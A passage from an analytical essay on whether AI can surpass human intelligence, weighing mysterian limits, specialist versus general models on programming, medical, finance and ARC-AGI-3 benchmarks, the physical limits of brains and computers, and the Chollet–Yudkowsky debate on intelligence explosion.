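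McGinn's claim about theories is doubtful. Physicists have inferred curved spacetime from the positions of stars on photographic plates, although spacetime is nothing like a star or a plate. Confident predictions that something can never be known also have a poor record. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Within about 25 years, chemists were identifying elements in the sun by splitting its light into a spectrum.

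Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry make a more basic objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They distinguish being unable to represent the right theory from being unable to grasp it intuitively. They argue that McGinn wants to show that people can't represent the theory that explains consciousness, but that his evidence concerns only what people find intelligible. Physicists can write down the theory of quantum mechanics, for example, and use it to predict experiments with great accuracy, though many of them say they can't picture what it describes.

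They extended this reply with the physicist Taner Edis in *The End of Science?* (2020). They say that mysterians, as philosophers call people like McGinn, ask what an unaided brain can do, but scientists work with notation, instruments, computers and one another. No single person needs to hold a whole theory or experiment in mind. In 2015 two teams at CERN published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors, and presumably none of them could have vouched for every part of it alone. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis argue that people can combine such aids without known limit. Anyone who calls a question a permanent mystery should therefore show that no combination of aids would bring people closer to an answer.

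That demand is fair to make of McGinn, who claims to know which questions are closed, but too strict for Chomsky's more modest claim that some questions probably are. Nobody can survey all possible combinations of tools, so the failure to prove that a limit exists is very weak evidence against one.

Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, is much less confident about tools. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022), he calls language perhaps the most important aid to thought that people have developed, but emphasises how limited it is. Human language and human mathematics both consist of finite strings of symbols. Science has worked remarkably well within those limits, and Wolpert asks whether that is a lucky fact about the universe or whether people can't conceive of whatever doesn't fit this form.

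More notation wouldn't overcome a limit of this kind, so he identifies a real gap in the case for tools. But no method that ends in a written result could distinguish a universe with such hidden aspects from one without them. The limit, if it exists, would also apply to an AI running on a digital computer, because digital computers store everything as finite strings of symbols.

### Computing, checking and understanding

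People who argue about closed problems often mean different things by "solving" a problem. Someone may be able to compute an answer, check someone else's answer, or understand why an answer is right. A person can understand an answer they could not have computed, and can also compute one by following a procedure without understanding why it is right.

Checking an answer is often much easier than computing it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes most people some time, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Sometimes checking is harder. A strong Go program can find a better move than any professional player would, and a person who asks why the move is better may learn only that the program rates it more highly. They can watch the program win, but this tests how well it plays overall, not whether that particular move was better.

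Turing's result shows only that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a machine can. It does not show that people could check the machine's answer within a lifetime. Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers is about understanding, so it needs separate evidence. McGinn's claim that some problems are mysteries to humans is also about understanding. Even if he were right that people cannot understand consciousness, a machine might still compute exactly which brains are conscious, and people might have good reasons to trust it.

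A result in mathematics shows that the three abilities do not always go together. Three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple if $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. Mathematicians wondered whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included. A patient person can check the first half by going through a list of 7,824 colours. The proof of the second half takes up about 200 terabytes. At 10 bits a second, reading it would take more than 40,000 lifetimes of 120 years, so a computer program checked it. Nobody understands why the limit falls at 7,825, or knows whether there is a shorter proof that a person could follow.

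## Do general AI systems lose to specialised ones?

The program that checked the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples could do little else, whereas a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, will attempt almost any task described in words. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to keep outperforming general ones at the tasks that matter most. They advise researchers to build the strongest specialised systems they can, and to combine several when a job needs more than one.

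### The case for specialists

They argue that because resources are limited, a specialist will do better at its own task than a generalist with the same budget, as in the square-root example. In their view, competition then works like natural selection, because customers ignore an AI that costs too much or makes too many mistakes at the job they need done.

Goldfeder and colleagues also think that tasks interfere with one another when a single neural network learns them together. Training slightly adjusts the network's connections after each batch of examples. If training on one task strengthens a connection and training on another weakens it, progress on one undoes progress on the other. Researchers call this *negative transfer*. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that practice at one task also helps with another when the two have a common structure. Only experiments can show which effect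 is larger for a given set of tasks.

Many large models already contain specialised parts. In a *mixture of experts*, a small router sends each piece of text to only a few of the model's many subnetworks. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that uniform, all-purpose networks don't work well. They may be right, but the router and subnetworks still form one system that handles all the tasks, and the middle conclusion is about what a whole system can do.

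Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers chose the architecture and training data for that problem alone, and it was more accurate than earlier methods. But those methods were also designed for proteins, so AlphaFold's success doesn't show that specialised systems beat general ones. A chatbot is unlikely to match AlphaFold unaided, but one that can run other programs could use AlphaFold, as biologists do.

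Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal they call *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, measured by how fast a system learns new skills. They count only useful tasks but don't define "useful". The goal fits awkwardly with their case for specialists, because a system that could quickly learn to beat people at any task people can do would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, even if it specialised for each task.

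They also doubt that today's language models can reach this goal. These models write one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability $e$ of being a mistake, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens contains none is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

If a model makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be free of mistakes only 37 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that models never notice and correct their own mistakes, but recent models do.

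### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) directly compares a specialised system with a general one. The company had trained o1, a general model, to reason at length in writing before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, it made a specialised version called o1-ioi by training o1 further on hard programming problems. Its engineers then designed a contest procedure in which the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted at most 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

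OpenAI's next general model, o3, had more training of the kind that produced o1, but no procedure designed for contests. The company rated its models on simulated contests from the website Codeforces:

| System | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the full contest procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
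| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

On the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), o1-ioi, an OpenAI model specialised for competitive programming, scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. o3, a later general-purpose model, scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

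o3 had also learned to do part of what the engineers had designed by hand. When it couldn't easily tell whether a fast program was right, it wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small cases, and compared the results.

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, but o3, the next general model, scored 1,051 points above o1. This suggests that a specialist can beat the general model it came from and still lose to the next one. The comparison is uneven because o3 was newer and had more training, possibly including a great deal of programming. A version of o3 specialised for contests might well have beaten the general o3.

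Later work found much the same pattern. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, without modifying it. They added a procedure that generated many programs, grouped and ranked them, and chose which to submit. With this procedure, the model reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IOI problems.

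In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) made specialists from two of Nvidia's Nemotron models. They trained them on worked solutions to contest problems, written by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the percentage of points or problems each model got with a single attempt on the IOI, the ICPC (a university contest) and the test collection LiveCodeBench Pro.

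| Model | Contest training | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | No | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron Nano | Yes | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron Ultra | No | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Nemotron Ultra | Yes | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 56.8 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | No | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

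The small specialist, Nano, roughly matched the untuned Ultra while using only 3 billion parameters (internal settings) per token, compared with Ultra's 55 billion. This is the best evidence here for the argument from limited resources. But the other three general models, including the one that generated the specialists' training material, all beat both specialists on the IOI and the ICPC.

Ficek and colleagues then added a procedure that submits ten programs, uses the resulting scores to write better ones, and repeats this five times. It raised the larger specialist's score on the IOI 2025 problems from 304 points to 502, whereas contest training had added about 31. In 2026 they entered an improved version in an unofficial run under the contest's limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. They believe no AI system had beaten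 the top contestant before. So a specialist holds the record, but more of its advantage seems to come from the procedure than from specialised training, and a general model can use such a procedure too.

### Medicine, finance and mathematics

The evidence on whether hospitals and investors should buy specialised AI is mixed. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. The study used 500 exam questions, 500 items measuring agreement with expert clinicians, and 100 real questions from doctors. Twelve clinicians judged the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written them.

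| System | Exam questions (%) | Agreement with clinicians (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The general models also did better on the doctors' questions, where the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. Some differences are small, such as Claude's three-question lead over OpenEvidence on the 500-question exam. The makers of the clinical tools don't disclose which models they build on. If those are older general models with medical sources attached, the study compares newer general models with older ones, and is weak evidence on whether specialising in medicine helps.

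A specialised model beat general ones in a finance test. According to The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab wanted an AI to sort documents as the fund's investors would, for instance by deciding whether an article mattered to an executive. Given a basic instruction, general models got about half the cases right. With instructions written by experts, the best reached 78.2 per cent. The companies then retrained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on examples that Bridgewater's investors had corrected. It reached 84.7 per cent and cost nearly 14 times less to run.

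The two companies ran this test themselves, and Thinking Machines Lab sells the retraining service. The result is still believable, because the retrained model won by learning from Bridgewater's unpublished judgements, which the rival models weren't trained on. Nothing suggests that a broader model would have learned less from the same examples. Private knowledge could keep specialised models ahead in many businesses for a long time, but it doesn't limit what a general model can learn.

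The winning specialists in finance and programming also began as general models. Their makers took a network that had learned from a huge range of text and trained it further. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' emphasis on adaptation, but it counts against the contrast they draw between breadth and performance, because these specialists depended on breadth.

General models have produced their most surprising results in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, has solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This old conjecture states that any network that can't be split by removing one link has a set of loops that together run along every link exactly twice. The same model has finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. Neither result compares the model with a specialised one, but they are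 hard to reconcile with the idea that a single network can do research mathematics only by giving up everything else.

### Notes, tools and ARC-AGI-3

Tools help AI systems in much the same ways as they help people. A model that can run code can test its program instead of predicting whether it works, and one that can take notes doesn't have to work everything out again at each step. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much note-taking matters.

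The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the goal and rules by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people needed, so it depends on how quickly the player learns as well as on whether they finish. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, although people can solve every game.

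ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the general model that OpenAI released in September 2026. They come from two *harnesses*, the software that passes information between a model and a game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's own system for managing memory. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize tested the model with different amounts of reasoning:

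| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's memory management, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with the maximum. Both columns describe the same model, so the gap doesn't show progress over time. It mainly measures how much worse the model does when it loses its earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

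The harness's two memory settings contain nothing about these games, and OpenAI also uses them in its ordinary products, so the gap doesn't show that engineers built the solution into the harness. In July the company tried the settings with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, and the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Better memory helped the older model a great deal but left it far from solving the benchmark.

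ARC Prize reports both figures because the standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it. With that memory, Astra learned faster than people. At the maximum setting, it needed fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who finished the level.

This is strong evidence that one model can learn many unfamiliar tasks, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Twenty-five of them have been public since the benchmark's launch, so OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system was one.

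In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code, and it made its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path. It later added programs to fight, to predict patrols, and to check its predictions against what happened. A general AI thus went beyond its built-in abilities by making specialised tools, as people do. This suggests that the contrast between general and specialised AI is partly false, because a system can be general by making or finding the specialised tools it needs.

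In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Krakauer who reinterpreted the ferret experiments) goes further, arguing that a pure general intelligence is no longer well defined. People's greatest intellectual advances came from language, notation and institutions, he argues, so intelligence belongs to the person and the tools together. He compares testing a modern AI without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

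He is right that a test without tools badly underestimates what a system can achieve, but it can still be useful to know what the model itself contributes. A test that allows every tool can't distinguish someone who can multiply 347 by 286 on paper from someone who needs a calculator to do it.

### A general factor for machines

Krakauer mainly tests whether AI models have a general factor like the one in human test scores. He treats 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as mental tests. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data to compare, every pair correlates positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on five central benchmarks, a single factor accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people.

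Much of this reflects progress over time. Later models are better than early ones at everything, which alone would produce a general factor. When Krakauer removes this steady improvement, the share falls to 77 per cent. When he compares only models of about the same age, the share is 92 per cent for those released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent for those released in the following six months. He thinks it fell between the two periods because companies had begun to specialise, for example in code or long chains of reasoning.

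Each of those two periods has only seven models, so the fall could be partly chance. The benchmarks were also getting too easy for the best models. When all the scores are close to the maximum, little variation is left for any factor to explain. A sharper fall to 64 per cent after September 2024 is based on only four models and four benchmarks, and Krakauer says he can't confirm the second factor that seems to appear there.

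He also looks for trade-offs that the general factor may hide. Once he subtracts that factor from the five sets of scores, seven of the ten correlations between them become negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that a model's gains in one ability come with losses in another.

This inference doesn't work, because the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. All five benchmarks count about equally towards the general factor, so taking it away leaves roughly each model's deviations from its own average. Those deviations have to add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. For $K$ tests whose deviations vary by similar amounts, the average correlation has to be about

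$$-\frac{1}{K - 1}$$

which is −0.25 for five tests, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The pattern within the correlations could still be informative. Competition mathematics and hard science questions, for instance, remain positively correlated. But the negative average would appear even if improving at one task never cost a model anything at another.

### Strange intelligence

A single factor can summarise an AI's scores on a set of benchmarks without showing failures that would surprise people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for minds whose strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern from ours. For example, an AI can write computer programs and still miscount, or mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They expect AI to combine abilities far above the human level with others far below it,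 and they reject the idea that it will progress in a line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence.

They argue that nobody can count all the goals and environments a mind might face, or say how much each should matter. Any single score therefore depends on how someone chooses to weight them, as with Legg and Hutter's measure.

One absurd mistake doesn't prove that an AI lacks general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't prove that a person can't think. A high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that an AI has general intelligence either. IQ tests are useful for people because those who do well at puzzles tend to have other abilities too, which may not be true of machines.

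The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many benchmarks into one number, which can hide large improvements on individual tests. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index at its launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra more than doubled Sol's score on a test of automating office work, from 18.1 to 41.4 per cent, and scored about eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness.

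*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 post on the blog thezvi, reported similar results from a newer version of the index, with the leading models tied at 62 unless one of them ran at its most expensive setting. The post describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but very bad at working out what a user wants. This is one blogger's summary of mostly negative feedback, but an index built from well-defined tasks would probably miss that weakness.

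A single number still has some value. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that it loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. The older benchmarks Krakauer studied are strongly correlated, so one number keeps most of the information. But those benchmarks are similar to one another, since they mostly consist of questions or exercises with one right answer. The index works worst for skills unlike those it includes.

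Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to remain better than machines at some things as long as the two have different designs. This is close to the middle conclusion, but strangeness alone doesn't support it. A decathlete may be much better at throwing than at running and still beat a child in all ten events. Similarly, an AI's abilities could be very uneven and still all exceed a human's. Whether people keep any advantage depends on how far AI improves at its worst tasks, which in early 2026 included handling objects and making sense of everyday scenes.

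### Kelly's and Hoel's claims from 2017

Kelly's 2017 argument that intelligence has no single scale has held up well, and the concept of strange intelligence is a more careful version of it. His prediction that no single AI would outdo people at everything is still literally true. But he based it on trade-offs between abilities, and general models have since improved at mathematics, medicine and programming at the same time.

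The Intrinsic Perspective lists another of his objections, that cost will limit machines that imitate human thought. ARC Prize's figures give this some support. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, while the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. This large difference in efficiency limits how cheaply a machine can think, but not which problems it can solve.

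Hoel made the riskier prediction in 2017, when he wrote that even if someone built an AI that did fairly well across a broad range of problems, specialists would outcompete it, and that "It's the generalists who are being replaced." But the general models did better than the clinical tools in medicine, and in programming they have repeatedly overtaken earlier specialists. Hoel also cited the failure of simple programs to do well across a range of computer games. Astra has since done very well across a range of games that it had to learn as it played.

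Hoel accepts much of this in the undated note at the end of the essay and drops the middle conclusion. He now grants that an agent doesn't need to switch between separate modules to do well at several tasks. But he keeps his No Free Lunch principle, which was his reason for expecting generalists to lose, and says that true superintelligence would contradict the broad lessons of evolutionary theory. He doesn't explain in the note why the principle would rule out a system that goes well beyond people if it allows a single system to match them at every kind of task.

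## Do the limits of the human brain carry over to machines?

A limit on human thinking applies to machines only if they share its cause. Anyone who argues that AI is bounded near the human level because people are bounded therefore has to find a cause that applies to both. Many human limits come from living cells, scarce food or inherited body plans, which don't constrain computers. But computers also use energy, take up space and learn from information that somebody has to collect, so they could have limits of their own.

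*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits. People have little time to learn, a single brain to compute with, and no way to copy what one brain has learned into another. Griffiths thinks these limits explain many human strengths. People learn from few examples because anyone who needed thousands to recognise a tiger would not have survived. They break problems into parts because a brain can't plan all the way to a distant goal. They teach, talk and build up culture because they can't share memories directly.

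One of his examples is the Rubik's Cube. Computers have found how to solve any arrangement in at most 20 moves, but the solutions fill an enormous table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a booklet. Griffiths describes such compromises with *rational metareasoning*, a theory of how much thinking is worth doing. An ideal thinker chooses the computation $c$ that gives the highest value of

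$$\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_{c}[u(a)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the estimated value of the best available action after the computation, and the second is the penalty for the computation. Suppose a minute of thought finds a plan worth 10 points and an hour finds one worth 12. If the penalty is 0.1 points per minute, the quick plan scores 9.9 and the slow plan scores 6. If the penalty is 0.001 points per minute, the quick plan scores 9.999 and the slow plan scores 11.94. Human shortcuts may therefore be nearly ideal for a slow brain but far from ideal for a machine with a small penalty for computation.

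### Six limits compared

| Limit | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 20 watts | 1,000 watts for one Nvidia B200 chip |
| Size | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a building |
| Signal speed | 1 to 100 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Working memory | About four items | Billions of digits, stored exactly |
| Experience to learn from | Less than a million hours | About 44 million hours of speech, for the text that trained GPT-3 |
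| Communication | About 39 bits a second in speech | 100 million bits a second on a good home connection |

The limit that sceptics have most often tried to apply to machines is energy. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, which is within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replies that most estimates of the brain's computing capacity imply a much lower figure. If Krauss were right, a 250-watt graphics chip would have one forty-billionth of a brain's capacity, yet such chips could already transcribe speech fairly well.

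Sandberg also objects that a machine doesn't have to do a task the way a brain does. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in well under a second, while a person needs about an hour. The brain therefore shows that a mind can run on 20 watts, but not how much power another design would need. Physics does set a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. On one estimate the brain discards 100 billion bits a second, which at that minimum would take less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, since the brain uses tens of billions of times more.

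Real chips are also far from that minimum, and how their efficiency compares with a brain's depends on the task. According to figures published in 2026, a B200 running a small language model for one user spends about 3 joules per token. A fast typist's brain spends about 10 joules per word, though it is also doing much else. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra cost far more to run than a brain does.

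The more important difference is that people can't increase their brains' energy supply. Their brains are also cooled by blood that is already at body temperature when it arrives. The owner of a data centre can add chips, power lines and cooling. The money and time this takes limit how much machine thinking there can be and how fast it grows, but they don't obviously limit how good it can be.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog essay replying to Kelly and Hoel, lists obstacles to a better human brain, including limits on size and signal speed. More tissue needs more energy and produces more heat, smaller neurons misfire, and long connections between distant areas take a lot of resources. The essay treats these as facts about cells that don't apply to silicon.

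That is mostly right, but distance matters to machines too. A fast nerve fibre takes 1.5 milliseconds to carry a signal across 15 centimetres of brain, and in that time light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres. A machine spread over a whole region could therefore have delays no longer than a brain's. But a chip that performs a billion operations a second could perform 1.5 million during that delay. Engineers have to keep chips close together for much the same reason that evolution kept neurons close together, although machines work at far higher speeds. Brains even have an advantage here because they pack their wiring into three dimensions. *Making BREAD* (2018) contrasts this with the layout of electronic chips.

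Computers have exact memories, but the neural networks that run on them often don't. *Limits to Learning* notes that artificial networks seem to remember no more accurately than natural ones, and that both rely on external storage. Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its software kept its earlier reasoning. So limited memory holds back current models too, but better software can reduce the problem.

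Machines' greater experience is less of an advantage than it looks. GPT-3 needed text equivalent to about 5,000 years of continuous speech, while children learn to talk from far less. Griffiths suggests that evolution gave people something like the training a model gets in advance, so each person starts with assumptions that suit the world. A machine's training may eventually serve the same purpose. After vast amounts of training on other things, Astra learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than a typical person.

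Machines have their clearest advantage in communication. A person would need more than 30 years to read a 5-gigabyte file aloud, while a good home connection transfers it in under seven minutes. If the file is a trained network, the copy can immediately do whatever the original could, whereas people have to train each new generation from the beginning. But copying works only between networks of the same design, so Nvidia's Nemotron models had to learn from worked solutions produced by DeepSeek's models, much as a pupil learns from a textbook.

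Some machines face all at once the limits that humans face. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe, which has to act on its own with little power and a slow connection to Earth. He expects such a machine to need something like human intelligence. Most machines don't face all these limits together, so he expects their intelligence to be different from ours, though not necessarily better or worse.

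### Could people already be at the maximum?

None of the six limits keeps machines near the human level, but intelligence itself could have a ceiling. Kelly argues that temperature, space, time and speed are finite, so reason presumably is too. He then asks what evidence shows that people aren't already at the limit.

We can't infer where a quantity's limit is from the fact that it is finite. Human body temperature is finite, for example, but any kitchen oven can get hotter. Kelly is right that people who place the limit of intelligence far above the human level also need a reason. They have several, whereas he offers no evidence for placing it at or near that level.

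The "organic lunches" essay gives one reason to expect that machines could improve on the human brain. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and in a social species that often depended on being liked or on borrowing other people's ideas. Brains also had to run a body. A designer who wanted only to predict and influence the world could allocate resources differently. The essay adds that a machine could switch between styles of thought. If a better memory interfered with creativity, for instance, it could turn one down while using the other, which people can hardly do. The argument is good, but the essay probably discounts social skill too much. Persuasion is one of the tasks that give power, and selection for it may have been stronger than selection for mathematical ability.

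*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), argues more simply that even if all of Kelly's claims are true, a superintelligence doesn't have to be unlimited or humanlike, because "it only needs to outperform us". The post also rejects his claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing when intelligence has many dimensions. It gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of these, so nobody needs a single scale to say who is the better player.

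A commenter objects that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder but not those of intelligence. That makes it hard to say when a machine has overtaken people at everything. But the objection doesn't support Kelly's suggestion about the maximum, because machines can pass people gradually, one skill at a time, as the post predicts. They have already passed people at arithmetic, chess and Go.

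### Three days of Go

Go is the most striking example because people had studied it for thousands of years. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. These games were used to train a neural network to predict the program's own chosen moves and the eventual winner. The improved network made the program's search for moves better, which produced stronger games to learn from.

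AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports. It also found advanced strategies that no human player had discovered, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017).

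Even with centuries of books and teaching, the best human Go players had played well below what is possible, so it would have been wrong to infer the limits of Go from the limits of human players.

It is much harder to infer anything from Go about open-ended work, such as running a company or finding a cure for a disease. A Go program is given the exact rules, can play millions of practice games in a few days, and gets a clear result from each one. A company's managers don't know all the rules of their market, can't replay a bad year, and may disagree about whether a decision succeeded. Programming and mathematics fall in between. They are far more varied than Go, but a computer can run a program or check a formal proof, which gives a learner clear results to practise on. General models have improved quickly in both, so Go was a good guide to work that a machine can check, but we can't infer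 from it how well the method works where nobody can check.

### Better brains or a better civilisation

In his 2017 essay against an "intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that a better brain would bring little benefit by itself, because human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. As MIRI quotes him, "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He thought that if brainpower alone gave people control over the world, those with exceptionally high IQs would already have it. He also expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI over a long time, and thought no single AI could then do the same work alone.

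Chollet could accept that a much better brain is possible and still expect it to achieve little without a better civilisation around it, so his argument doesn't imply that human intelligence is the maximum possible.

Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees' environment also limited them, and even the cleverest chimpanzees built no rockets, but a species with better brains still reached the moon. He argues that the lives of geniuses are weak evidence about the limits of intelligence because people vary so little compared with possible minds. Einstein's brain, for example, wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster.

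Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample to Chollet's view, which would suggest that nobody could master Go without the culture of Go. This is true of people. Yudkowsky doubts that even the mathematician John von Neumann could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. Human civilisation also taught itself, so Yudkowsky sees no reason why a machine couldn't relearn how to reason or do science in the same way.

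AlphaGo Zero depended on civilisation for its chips, its algorithm and the rules of Go, as Chollet could point out. But this dependence did not stop the program from surpassing everything that civilisation knew about the game.

Yudkowsky also questions how well human brains combine. Thousands of people, led by four chess masters, discussed their moves on an online forum and still lost a game to Garry Kasparov. This shows that a large group can perform worse than one very capable person. But it was a single game, and the group chose its moves by vote. Scientists divide up the work, which suits large groups much better.

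### Waiting for experiments

In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet grants that systems can improve themselves, but his strongest point is that improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. Kelly suggests that this bottleneck might be the need for experiments. Cells grow at their own pace, so experiments on ageing take years however clever the biologist is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

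Yudkowsky estimates that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50 times. We can work out what this assumes. If researchers spend a share $w$ of their time waiting for things that can't go faster, and do the rest $k$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{w + (1 - w)/k}$$

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
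| 1.9% | 50 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 |

Yudkowsky's guess thus requires waiting to take up less than 2 per cent of the work. That seems low even for AI research, where the experiments run on computers, and it is surely too low for studies of ageing. But he expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would lower the share. The formula also leaves out the time saved by better ideas, since someone who designs one decisive experiment instead of ten poor ones avoids nine rounds of waiting.

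Chollet claimed that science has made only steady progress even though the number of scientists and the quality of their tools have grown enormously. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades, but blames bureaucracy and doesn't expect a single AI to have the same trouble. He gives no evidence for this, and it is the weakest part of his reply. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who liked parts of Chollet's essay, thinks scientific progress has actually been accelerating, because its results become tools for more science. He adds that even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours.

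### Is data the bottleneck?

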